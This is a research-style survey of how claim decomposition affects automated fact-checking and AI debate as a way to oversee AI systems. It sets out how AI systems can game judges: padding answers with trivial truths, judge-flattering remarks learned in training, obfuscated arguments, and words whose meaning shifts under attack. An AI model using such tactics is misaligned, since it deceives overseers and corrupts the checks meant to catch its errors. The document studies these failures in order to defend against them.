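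However, the higher scores are not evidence that the method is more accurate. The prompt asks the checker to answer from both the reference document and context taken from the biography being tested, so the checker may accept a claim because the biography repeats it. DnDScore changed 16.5 percent of labels from false to true and only 0.5 percent from true to false, which could mean that it resolves ambiguity well or that it makes the checker lenient. Wanner and colleagues support DnDScore with examples, but only a comparison with human labels could distinguish between the two explanations.

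### Keeping the conditions attached

Some claims make little sense without their conditions. For example, a decomposer might split "France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments" into separate claims about the population, the year and the exclusion. The population claim then has no date. But if the decomposer keeps the details together, one wrong detail makes the whole claim false.

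*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to avoid both problems by storing a core claim with a list of labelled conditions, called qualifiers. For France, the core claim is the population, and the qualifiers are the year and the exclusion. The checker sees all three together but marks which of them is wrong. The core claim and each qualifier count as one unit in the score, so a statement with $m$ qualifiers has $m + 1$ units. With a single error, the statement about France scores two out of three.

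On biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores were the closest to the human scores with all five language models tested. They differed from the human scores by 7.9 to 8.5 points on average, depending on the model, compared with 8.5 to 10.1 for RefChecker, which turns conditions into separate claims, and 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore, which keeps them inside one sentence. When Liu and colleagues counted each core claim and its qualifiers as a single unit, TriQua's error rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points, so the improvement depended on partial credit. The human scores came from annotators who had counted atomic claims, which favours any method that also counts small units.

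Partial credit can be too generous. Suppose the text had claimed that France had 64.5 million people in 1950, when the real number was about 42 million. The checker could mark either the year or the population as wrong. Either way, the statement would keep two thirds of its credit, although it would mislead anyone who wanted to know the population in 1950.

TriQua also did better than the other two splitting methods when language models had to pass or fail short, difficult claims using supplied evidence. But the models did better still when they were given each claim whole. With the larger of two models, the F1 score was 85.9 for TriQua and 86.2 for whole claims. With the smaller one, the scores were 83.5 and 87.6. Much of the gap came from true claims that TriQua rejected because one failed part failed the whole claim. Liu and colleagues examined 50 errors made with the smaller model and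 found that excessive strictness was a major cause, along with faulty or ambiguous labels in the test. So qualifiers do ease the trade-off between size and context, mainly by making it easier to see which part of a claim is wrong.

### Padding a list with easy truths

Repeated context can also distort any score based on the fraction of leaves supported. If the decomposer adds "the American filmmaker" to two sentences about Quentin Tarantino and then splits them, the list contains "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" twice. Both copies count as supported, which raises the score.

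For a text with $k$ supported claims out of $n$, adding $t$ easy true claims changes the score to

$$\frac{k + t}{n + t}$$

A text with five supported claims out of ten scores 50 percent. Adding 40 trivially true claims, such as "Tarantino is a person", would raise the score to 90 percent without correcting any of the five errors.

Jiang and colleagues' *Core* (2024) shows that popular scores of this type often rate obvious or repetitive text highly. It adds a filter after the split, which uses optimisation to try to keep informative claims and remove those that repeat each other. The remaining claims go to whichever checker the researchers were already using. *Core* reports that the filter made several scores more resistant to repetitive and uninformative text.

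When Wanner and colleagues ran the filter on their biographies, it cut the average list of atomic claims from 43.5 to 24.0. The score fell only from 33.0 to 32.3 percent, so the repeated claims had passed about as often as the rest. The score fell more, from 44.6 to 40.9 percent, for claims split from sentences that already stood alone, where repeated context was common. Even after filtering, one list had several versions of the claim that Dr. Dre was a rapper.

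So padding doesn't seem to raise the score of ordinary text much, unless the decomposer adds it. *Core* is more concerned about systems that can be trained to maximize the score. An AI system rewarded for a high fraction of supported claims can raise its reward by adding obvious truths, without correcting any errors.

If an argument passes only when every leaf is true, padding it with true leaves can't make up for a false one. But this rule doesn't catch errors in a text whose leaves are all true.

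### True events in a false order

Suppose someone writes that Maria stopped paying her rent and that her landlord turned off the heating. Most readers would conclude that he was retaliating. If he turned off the heating first, and Maria withheld the rent because of it, the account leads them to blame the wrong person. Yet a decomposer could split the account into two true leaves, "Maria stopped paying her rent" and "The landlord turned off Maria's heating".

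Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test for this kind of error called MontageLie. It has 1,303 examples based on recaps of television episodes and summaries of books. Each accurate summary has false versions that contain the same events in a different order. In one story, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing before the violence, so that it seems to have provoked it.

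The errors in MontageLie are all in the order of events, from which readers infer false causes. Its four difficulty levels differ in how many pairs of events are out of order, from 80 to 90 percent at the easiest level to 5 to 15 percent at the hardest. Two annotators reviewed 200 of the false versions and found that the meaning had changed in at least 96 percent at every level. But they compared each one with the accurate summary, so this doesn't show how often an ordinary reader would notice the change.

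The table shows how well some automated evaluators told accurate summaries from false ones, measured by AUC. AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen accurate summary higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 50.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Easy | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o mini | atomic claims | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
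| AlignScore | sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | the whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | the whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o mini | claims and their order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, while the same language model scored 14 points higher when it read the whole text. The models were fairly small ones from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better on whole texts. But a stronger checker wouldn't help FActScore much, because the claims it receives don't include the order of events.

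DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims whose order doesn't matter, such as the number of hearts an octopus has. It checks every claim against the source, then lists the supported events in the order given by the source and in the order given by the text. The score is

$$\alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1 - \alpha) \, S_D$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of claims that describe events, $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that the source supports, and $S_{EO}$ is the share of pairs of events in the right order.

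Suppose an account of Maria's dispute has five events and five descriptions, all true, and the only error is that the rent and the heating are in the wrong order. Five events make ten pairs, and nine are in the right order, so $S_{EO}$ is 0.9 and the score is $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.95$. The error reverses the account's meaning but lowers the score by 0.05, the same amount as swapping two unrelated neighbouring events would. DoveScore measures how disordered a text is, which may be why it does worst at the hardest level, where only a few events are out of place.

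A decomposer could handle Maria's case more directly by adding a third leaf, "The landlord turned off the heating after Maria stopped paying". Any judge with the dates could reject it. But $n$ events form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 190 for 20 events, so the decomposer has to decide which pairs matter.

### Two lives in one biography

Splitting a biography into claims can also hide that it mixes up two people with the same name. If it gives Dick Hanley both the swimmer's medals and the footballer's coaching career, each claim is true of a Dick Hanley, but the biography as a whole describes neither man. Chiang and Lee (*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, 2024) found that four widely used open language models tended to write such mixtures. FActScore rated them too highly, and so did citation recall, a measure of how well a text's sources support it. Chiang and Lee's version of FActScore for texts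 with ambiguous names scored the models more than 10 percent lower than the original did.

Unlike the Ann Jansson biography, this one has no single subject for the decomposer to restore. If the decomposer decides that the biography is about the swimmer and writes "Dick Hanley, the swimmer" in every leaf, the leaves about the footballer's achievements fail. If it works on each leaf separately, it can write "the swimmer" in some leaves and "the footballer" in others, whichever fits, and all of them pass. This repairs the error one leaf at a time, so the judges never see it. To prevent this, the decomposer has to settle the identity once for the whole text.

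The mixed "month" in Maria's two leases works in much the same way, with one word standing for two things.

### The branch that nobody drew

So far the missing information was somewhere in the text, and a careful decomposer could have kept it. An argument can also leave something out altogether, like the extra £90 for heating at Hill Road. Whoever judges whether the root claim follows from the subclaims then has to notice that one is missing, and people are bad at this.

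Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of a study from 1978, showed experienced mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. It had seven main branches:

- a flat battery
- a fault in the starting system
- a fault in the ignition system
- a fault in the fuel system
- other engine problems
- vandalism or mischief
- all other problems

One group of mechanics saw the full tree, imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree without three of its main branches. If these mechanics had noticed what was missing, they would have counted those cases under "all other problems". Their estimate for that category was higher than the first group's, but only by about half as much as it should have been.

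Suppose the first group assigns 40 of the 100 cars to the three branches that the second group can't see. The second group should then add 40 cars to "all other problems". If it adds only 20, it wrongly assigns the other 20 to the branches it can see, so those causes look more common than they are.

The result suggests that a catch-all leaf such as "Nothing else affects the cost" may not solve the problem. The mechanics were experts on cars and saw a catch-all branch, yet they still underestimated what belonged in it. Fischhoff and colleagues found the same insensitivity to omissions in students. In Ought's film test, too, judges had overlooked missing evidence in most of the trees they wrongly accepted, including the argument about the banned film.

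Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may fail to think of causes that the tree doesn't list, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The researchers varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and they separately observed how people came up with causes and how they sorted them. The main explanation was that unlisted causes didn't come to mind, though uncertainty about the categories sometimes added to the effect. Telling judges to be more suspicious of whoever split the claim might therefore not be enough, because they would still have to think of what was left out.

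Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when the tree showed it as two separate pieces. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general theory around this kind of effect in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description $A$ has some support $s(A)$, and the judged probability that $A$ is true rather than $B$ is

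$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

If $A$ covers two separate possibilities, $A_1$ and $A_2$, spelling them out can increase its support:

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

Suppose $A$ and $B$ each have a support of 1, so people give $A$ a 50 percent chance. If the two parts of $A$ have a support of 0.7 each, naming them raises the support for $A$ to 1.4 and its judged probability to $1.4/2.4$, or 58 percent, although nobody has learned anything new. Naming the parts of $B$ instead would lower the judged probability of $A$.

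In one such experiment, people put the chance that someone in the United States would die of cancer at 18 percent, of a heart attack at 22 percent, and of another natural cause at 33 percent, a total of 73 percent. Other people, asked about natural causes in general, said 58 percent.

The level of detail in a claim tree can therefore influence a judge even when every branch is accurate. Suppose the root claim is that Maria will face unexpected costs at Hill Road. This will probably seem more likely if the tree has separate branches for a broken boiler, a rise in council tax and damp than if it has a single branch for "unexpected costs". The effect applies when the branches are alternatives, any one of which would make the root true.

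### What a text suggests without stating it

A letting agent says, "The flat is on Hill Road, but it's safe." The decomposer produces "The flat is on Hill Road" and "The flat is safe". Both are true, but neither contains the suggestion that Hill Road is dangerous, which came from the word "but".

In philosophy of language, an implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it. Kekatos and colleagues, drawing on work by Chan and others, raise implicature as a limit on logical methods of fact-checking. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends on what the words mean, but readers may take more from the words than they state. A claim can therefore be logically sound and still mislead, and splitting a sentence may lose what it implied even if the split preserves its truth.

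Fact-checkers regularly have to catch claims that are technically true but misleading. Kekatos and colleagues give the examples of a genuine quotation without the sentence that qualified it, a real photograph from a different event, and a correct statistic about the wrong population. A judge who inspects only the quotation, photograph or statistic will find nothing wrong, because the error is in how it relates to the claim.

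The decomposer could add the implicature as another leaf, such as "Hill Road is usually unsafe". The judge could then check it, but the agent could fairly object that it never said that. Readers will also disagree about what a sentence implies, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters did about much simpler sentences. A decomposer that adds every possible implication will include claims the writer never intended, but one that adds none will pass much misleading writing.

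The problem is less serious for claims about numbers. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, a program that compares financial claims with companies' official filings and uses a logic solver to check the arithmetic. It accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. Tone matters much less in judging whether a company's profit rose by 12 percent than in judging whether a street is safe. But a correct percentage could still be part of a misleading story about why the profit rose.

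### When does a split preserve the truth?

For a text $c$ split into leaves $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, a natural criterion has two parts, with $\models$ meaning "implies":

$$c \models a_i \text{ for every } i \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_1 \wedge a_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge a_n \models c$$

The first part rules out leaves that add something to the text, and the second rules out splits that lose something from it. If both hold, the text is true exactly when all its leaves are true. An argument needs only the second part, with the root claim as $c$, because the root can be true even if a leaf is false.

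Researchers often measure the first part, and modern decomposers do well on it. In Wanner and colleagues' tests, 95.7 to 96.8 percent of the claims followed from the original sentence, however they combined splitting and rewriting. But the resulting scores ranged from 33.0 to 61.5 percent, so passing this test doesn't determine the verdict. In the errors about Maria's heating and Dick Hanley, the second part fails, because true leaves about the events or the two men don't imply the whole account.

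Kekatos and colleagues surveyed work up to August 2026 and found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth conditions, though they note that such a search can't prove that none exists. As a first step, they suggest stating this property in natural logic and testing whether current decomposers satisfy it. Natural logic is a way of reasoning directly about the wording of sentences, without translating them into symbols. For example, "Maria rents a flat" implies "Maria rents a home" because every flat is a home.

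The criterion is easier to state than to apply to ordinary sentences, where the implication may depend on who "she" is or what "month" means. The survey makes a similar point about programs that translate sentences into logic, where a solver's guarantee applies to the formula it receives, which may not match what the person wrote. A decomposer could also satisfy the criterion by leaving the text whole, so a separate test must check whether the leaves are easier to judge.

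More limited guarantees are possible when explicit rules connect a claim to its parts. Kekatos and colleagues describe ExFaKT, a program that uses general rules to replace a hard-to-check fact with easier ones. For example, given the rule that anyone born in a town was born in the country that contains it, a judge can confirm that Hitchcock was born in England by checking that he was born in Leytonstone and that Leytonstone is in England. If the rule holds, these two facts establish the claim, but few arguments for a course of action come with rules this dependable.

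Without a general criterion, researchers check for particular failures. Liu and colleagues cite Claimify, which tests whether the claims cover the original text, follow from it, and stand alone. They also cite FactLens, which checks for invented or redundant claims. A coverage check could catch a decomposer that left out the heating mentioned in the text. It wouldn't catch the lost order of two events if it only checked that each event was in the list.

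Relations between leaves need their own check. DoveScore checks order, and TriQua has qualifiers for cause and sequence, which can keep a "because" or "after" in the text attached to a claim. FactReasoner partly addresses this, because in its two fuller versions a passage retrieved for one leaf can also count for or against another. But it includes no direct links between leaves, and its main score still counts each leaf separately.

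An easy extra check is to give someone the leaves without the original text, ask them to write out what happened, and compare their account with the original. If they say that Maria's landlord started the dispute, or can't tell whether Dick Hanley is one man or two, the leaves have lost information. This check still wouldn't reveal a heating bill that the original never mentioned. Having someone list the costs of renting a flat before they see the friend's argument would probably help with that, because reading the argument first can make it harder to think of what it leaves out.

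## What if the party doing the splitting wants to win?

The friend who drew up Maria's claim tree might forget the heating bill but has no reason to hide it, whereas a letting agent on commission does. An AI system trained on a judge's approval has a similar incentive, because it is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer, right or wrong. If it also draws up the claim tree, it decides which claims become leaves, how to word them and, in some versions of debate, which leaf the judge sees.

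If the decomposer wants to win, it can steer its arguments towards the few leaves that people get wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary leaves is little reassurance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly predicts that optimisation pressure would concentrate the mistakes in AI-written safety research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

AI systems already learn to exploit their judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a language model trained to persuade an AI judge, with no opponent, learned to use impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Adding an opponent helped. When a second model criticised the answer and the first replied, training with a deliberately weakened judge gave nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no reply.

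The main protection that debate offers is an opponent who can point to the false leaf. It fails if the opponent can't find it.

### A leak that nobody can find

Suppose the agent tells Maria that the water pipes at Hill Road don't leak. The meter keeps turning when every tap is closed, so the agent and Maria's surveyor both know that water is escaping somewhere. The agent divides the pipes, most of them inside the walls, into 1,000 sections and states that each one is sound. If all 1,000 statements are true, the pipes don't leak. But one is false, and neither the agent nor the surveyor knows which. Whichever section the surveyor disputes, the judge will almost certainly open the wall and find a sound pipe.

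This is an obfuscated argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often construct one. They had been testing debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They had earlier fixed several other weaknesses in the rules, but they had no fix for this one.

Spot checks are nearly useless here. If one leaf out of $n$ is false and the judge checks $m$ of them at random, the chance of missing it is

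$$1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

If one of 1,000 leaves is false, twenty random checks miss it 98 percent of the time, and 500 checks miss it half the time. Checking every leaf may not settle the matter, because judges make mistakes. A judge who is right about 99 percent of leaves would call about ten true ones false, so any leaf she called false would have only a 9 percent chance of being false.

The judge can't reject every argument like this. If the building had no leak, an honest agent would present the same list of 1,000 sections, and a dishonest surveyor could reply that one of them must be leaking, though he couldn't say which. In both cases, one side says the risk of a flaw is small enough to ignore, the other says it isn't, and nearly every section the judge opens is sound.

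The honest surveyor could point to the meter, but the agent can reply that a meter can go wrong in hundreds of ways and that one of them must have happened.

Barnes and Christiano give a mathematical version. Quick tests can show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can split this into two claims, that it has no factors below some point and that it has none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, and that may be beyond any computer. The dishonest debater also says that the proof behind the quick test must contain an error somewhere.

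They don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in the proof would be much easier to find than factors, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. The physics arguments had no such giveaway, and as far as they could tell, someone could build an argument like these for every physics question they were studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how well the flaws were hidden.

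### How to hide a flaw from yourself

The person making one of these arguments doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. She picks an unrelated statement, A, that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, her first claim is false, and if A is true, her second claim is false because F is false. So one of her two claims is false, but she can't tell which.

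She can then split both claims in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C:

| Leaf | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| If B implies A, then A | A and B are both false |
| C implies that A implies F | A and C are both true |
| If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four leaves is false, and each has a 25 percent chance of being false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 leaves, and still only one is false.

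The debater's strategy is to pick a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After many repetitions, the debater either ends up defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

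Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for the honest side of two physics problems. Each tree had more than 20 claims, and much of it was still unexpanded. In one, the sides differed by at most about four percentage points on any leaf, for example 100 percent against 96. Barnes and Christiano say a judge would often need to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side, which they consider unreasonable. In Krishna's study of summaries, the freelancers only had to compare short clauses with a story, and they were right about 93 percent of the time.

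Amplification has a version of the problem too. In a comment on the post, Barnes describes a split that includes questions the AI system can't answer. The resulting tree gives a wrong verdict, and nobody can tell it from a good tree without expanding the whole tree.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that supervisors may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. Such an argument is either short enough to search or robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its lowest-level claims are false. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

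One early idea was to test whether the first debater could have known what she claims. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, the second debater may give the first a related problem whose answer he has secretly planted. Maria's surveyor could drill a small hole in a pipe and ask the agent to find it. If the agent can't, her assurance that another section is sound is weak evidence. The post reports that this test works in some cases and fails in others.

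### Words that change meaning under attack

A debater can also hide a flaw in an ambiguous word. Suppose the agent argues that the bills are included in the rent at Hill Road, so Maria will pay nothing extra for heating. The surveyor can dispute either the leaf or the step that follows from it:

| What the surveyor disputes | What the agent then says "bills" means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bills are included | Water and council tax | The lease confirms it |
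| So Maria pays nothing extra for heating | All household bills | The step is valid |

The agent wins both times, although no single meaning makes the whole argument work. A debate follows only one path down the tree, so the judge never hears the other definition. This is worse than the mismatched "month" in Maria's two leases, because the agent can wait to see which part is attacked before choosing a meaning.

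Barnes and Christiano propose cross-examination as a remedy. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the supervisor saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, without revealing which part of the argument is under attack. If the agent's copy says that "bills" includes heating, the lease shows that the leaf is false. If it says that heating is extra, the next step fails. To avoid both outcomes, the agent would have to contradict her copy, and the surveyor could quote the contradiction to the judge.

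Nobody can save a copy of a person, so in the human experiments a teammate took the place of the copy. The teammate could read the debate only up to the disputed statement and then had to answer questions about it.

Cross-examination doesn't expose an obfuscated argument. The saved copy can't say which pipe leaks, because the agent never knew.

### Asking for odds instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, no longer asks the opponent to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice, the prover, does the splitting, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probabilities:

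1. Alice answers the question and splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and Alice splits it in turn.
5. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

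Let $p$ be Bob's final probability, and let $o$ be 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. Alice's score for the round is

$$a\,(o - p)$$

where $a$ is 1 if she said that $p$ was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. Bob's score is the opposite. Alice also scores in earlier rounds if she correctly predicts how Bob's probability for a claim will conflict with his probabilities for its parts. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice who catches Bob in the end gains more than she lost on the way.

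The leaking pipes show why obfuscation stops paying. Suppose, for simplicity, that Alice makes all 1,000 claims in a single round. Bob says that exactly one section leaks, and gives each a 99.9 percent chance of being sound. Alice picks one and says that Bob's figure is too low. Her average score is

$$0.999 \times (1 - 0.999) + 0.001 \times (0 - 0.999) = 0$$

Saying "too high" also averages zero. To gain anything, she would have to know something about that section that Bob doesn't.

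The method therefore depends on Bob knowing roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on their post, Irving says the two should be the same AI model or similar ones. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to make arguments Bob can't defend against.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who knows the answers to all her subclaims, and whose argument is stable in a sense explained below, can secure a minimum average score whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps the average score from her wrong answers close to zero, using not too much more computing power than she has. So if training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly.

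The second result has practical limits. Bob's computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into a few parts at a time. The proof's method for constructing Bob also needs the true answers, so no developer could run it. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The guarantee covers Alice's average over many questions, so she could still win with a false answer to a particular one.

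The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error caused by its definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

### Which arguments survive

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose someone changes the answers to the subclaims, possibly in a coordinated way, but changes each one with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

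$$P(\text{the verdict changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A low $\rho$ means a robust argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds do. To reverse the majority, someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all studies). If they pick that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25 percent chance of being overturned and the verdict is certain to change, so $\rho$ is 4.

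For the pipes, changing one section is enough to change the verdict. If someone picks that section at random, each section has a 0.1 percent chance of being changed and the verdict is again certain to change, so $\rho$ is 1,000.

This hurts the honest agent when the building is sound. A dishonest Bob can insist that there is a leak and still give each section a 99.9 percent chance of being sound. Alice picks one, the judge finds it sound, and she scores 0.001, barely more than the dishonest agent, who averaged zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol errs on the side of safety by rejecting unstable arguments, even true ones.

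An honest Alice could try to find a more stable argument for the same answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, say she can find one when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but they ask whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. Maria's two rents would look like two independent pieces of evidence, even though both came from the same outdated website. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing methods such as debate may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

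### Does this rescue recursive decomposition?

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for splitting claims recursively. She explained that the new method doesn't solve the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. The difficulty had always been telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones. A supervisor could already stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but that meant losing honest ones too.

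Irving agreed. The post says it doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and he wanted more experiments with people, along with datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. He thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, suggested that Barnes might already have known that safety wasn't the issue, and that the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments.

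The proof shows that a supervisor can discourage obfuscation without asking anybody to find the flaw. But Barnes also seems right that requiring stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could hand mathematical subclaims to a program that checks proofs and save debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. That would help if most arguments divide into these two kinds. But a long argument for a course of action may well need many uncertain steps to hold at once, and no program can check them.

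Barnes also concedes that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on separate lines of evidence.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob respond to Alice's split in one of two ways. He can dispute a subclaim, or he can show that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. Suppose Alice says that her claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counted as supporting it don't. Checking twenty of those papers at random would find at least one such error more than 99 percent of the time. If she instead counts 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single error could reverse the result, and twenty checks would find it only 40 percent of the time. Bob can object that this split is too sensitive without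 checking any papers.

This method works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee covers each individual question. Being honest and correct is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. If the dispute goes through $d$ rounds of splitting, Bob has at least a 1 in $\rho^d$ chance of catching a false claim in a single debate, which is 1 in 1,024 when $\rho$ is 4 and there are five rounds. The supervisor therefore has to run the debate many times, but this is still far less work than checking the full tree, which has about 9.5 billion leaves if every split has 99 parts.

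Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only the answers people give and not how they reach them. All earlier theoretical work on debate treats judgement this way. So the loss of delicate but honest arguments isn't specific to one set of rules, and a substantially better method would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

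The proofs also assume that the human answers are correct. A judge who wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound leaves would make about ten such errors over 1,024 debates, while Bob could expect to expose a real flaw about once.

### When the judge is wrong at the leaf

The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute lists good human input as an assumption separate from the absence of obfuscated arguments. Human answers must reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions that debates actually produce. Because the plan uses an AI system to simulate the human judge, people's systematic errors must not be too large, and the simulation must not stray too far from the answers people would give.

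UK AISI expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Researchers could run trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well might not judge other subjects well. Where nobody knows the answers, researchers could look for familiar biases but might miss unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how low the rate of systematic error needs to be. Prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination, so Alice could still use a word in different senses in different subclaims.

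A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of a human judge who always rates gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she can word them to her advantage. Bob loses points whether he gives accurate probabilities, which disagree with the judge's, or predicts the judge's bias, which makes his probabilities contradict each other. Irving replied that such a bias could spoil even an evaluation of every branch, so changing the debate rules can remove only part of the problem. He was particularly worried about safety research, because people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

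*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial defence. Bob may overrule the human answers on a small share of questions, say 1 percent, and Alice wins only if her argument still holds afterwards. He has to commit to a rule in advance, and a saved copy of Bob could apply it, as in cross-examination. If Alice's argument depends on one leaf that people tend to misjudge, Bob can overrule that leaf, but if it depends on many separate leaves, he may not be able to overrule enough of them.

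It is hard to decide what the 1 percent should be a share of. If it is a share of all the questions people normally answer, Bob could overrule every answer that bears on Maria's choice of flat, because those are a tiny fraction of the total. He could then defeat any argument, true or false. A commenter raised this problem with an example about computer programs, and also asked how anyone could measure the human error rate without knowing the right answers. One reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could provide better answers for comparison. Another reply, which described its own proposal as not amazing, was to raise the share until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. That would set the share by how much overruling the system can undergo and still be useful, which may be less than the judges' real error rate.

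### Debates with human judges

Barnes and Christiano ran debates in which people narrowed a dispute down to a single claim, so their judges came closest to judging leaves. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five questions in a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition kept out people who might solve the debated problem unaided. Their report describes the problems they met and the rules they changed, but gives no figure for how often the judges were right.

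More recent studies do give rates, but for judges who read whole debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, on claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

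In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human decisions on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each participant saw one debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

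| Study | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser didn't. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, there were 140 sessions in which the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and the judge gave up the right answer in about half of them. The advantage of debate over a single adviser was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptical judges, though the 4.7 points could be due to chance.

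The 16-point gain reported by Carro and colleagues is weaker evidence than it appears. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the 95 percent interval for their final accuracy runs from roughly 48 to 68 percent, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. These judges also started ten points lower than those who heard a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy.

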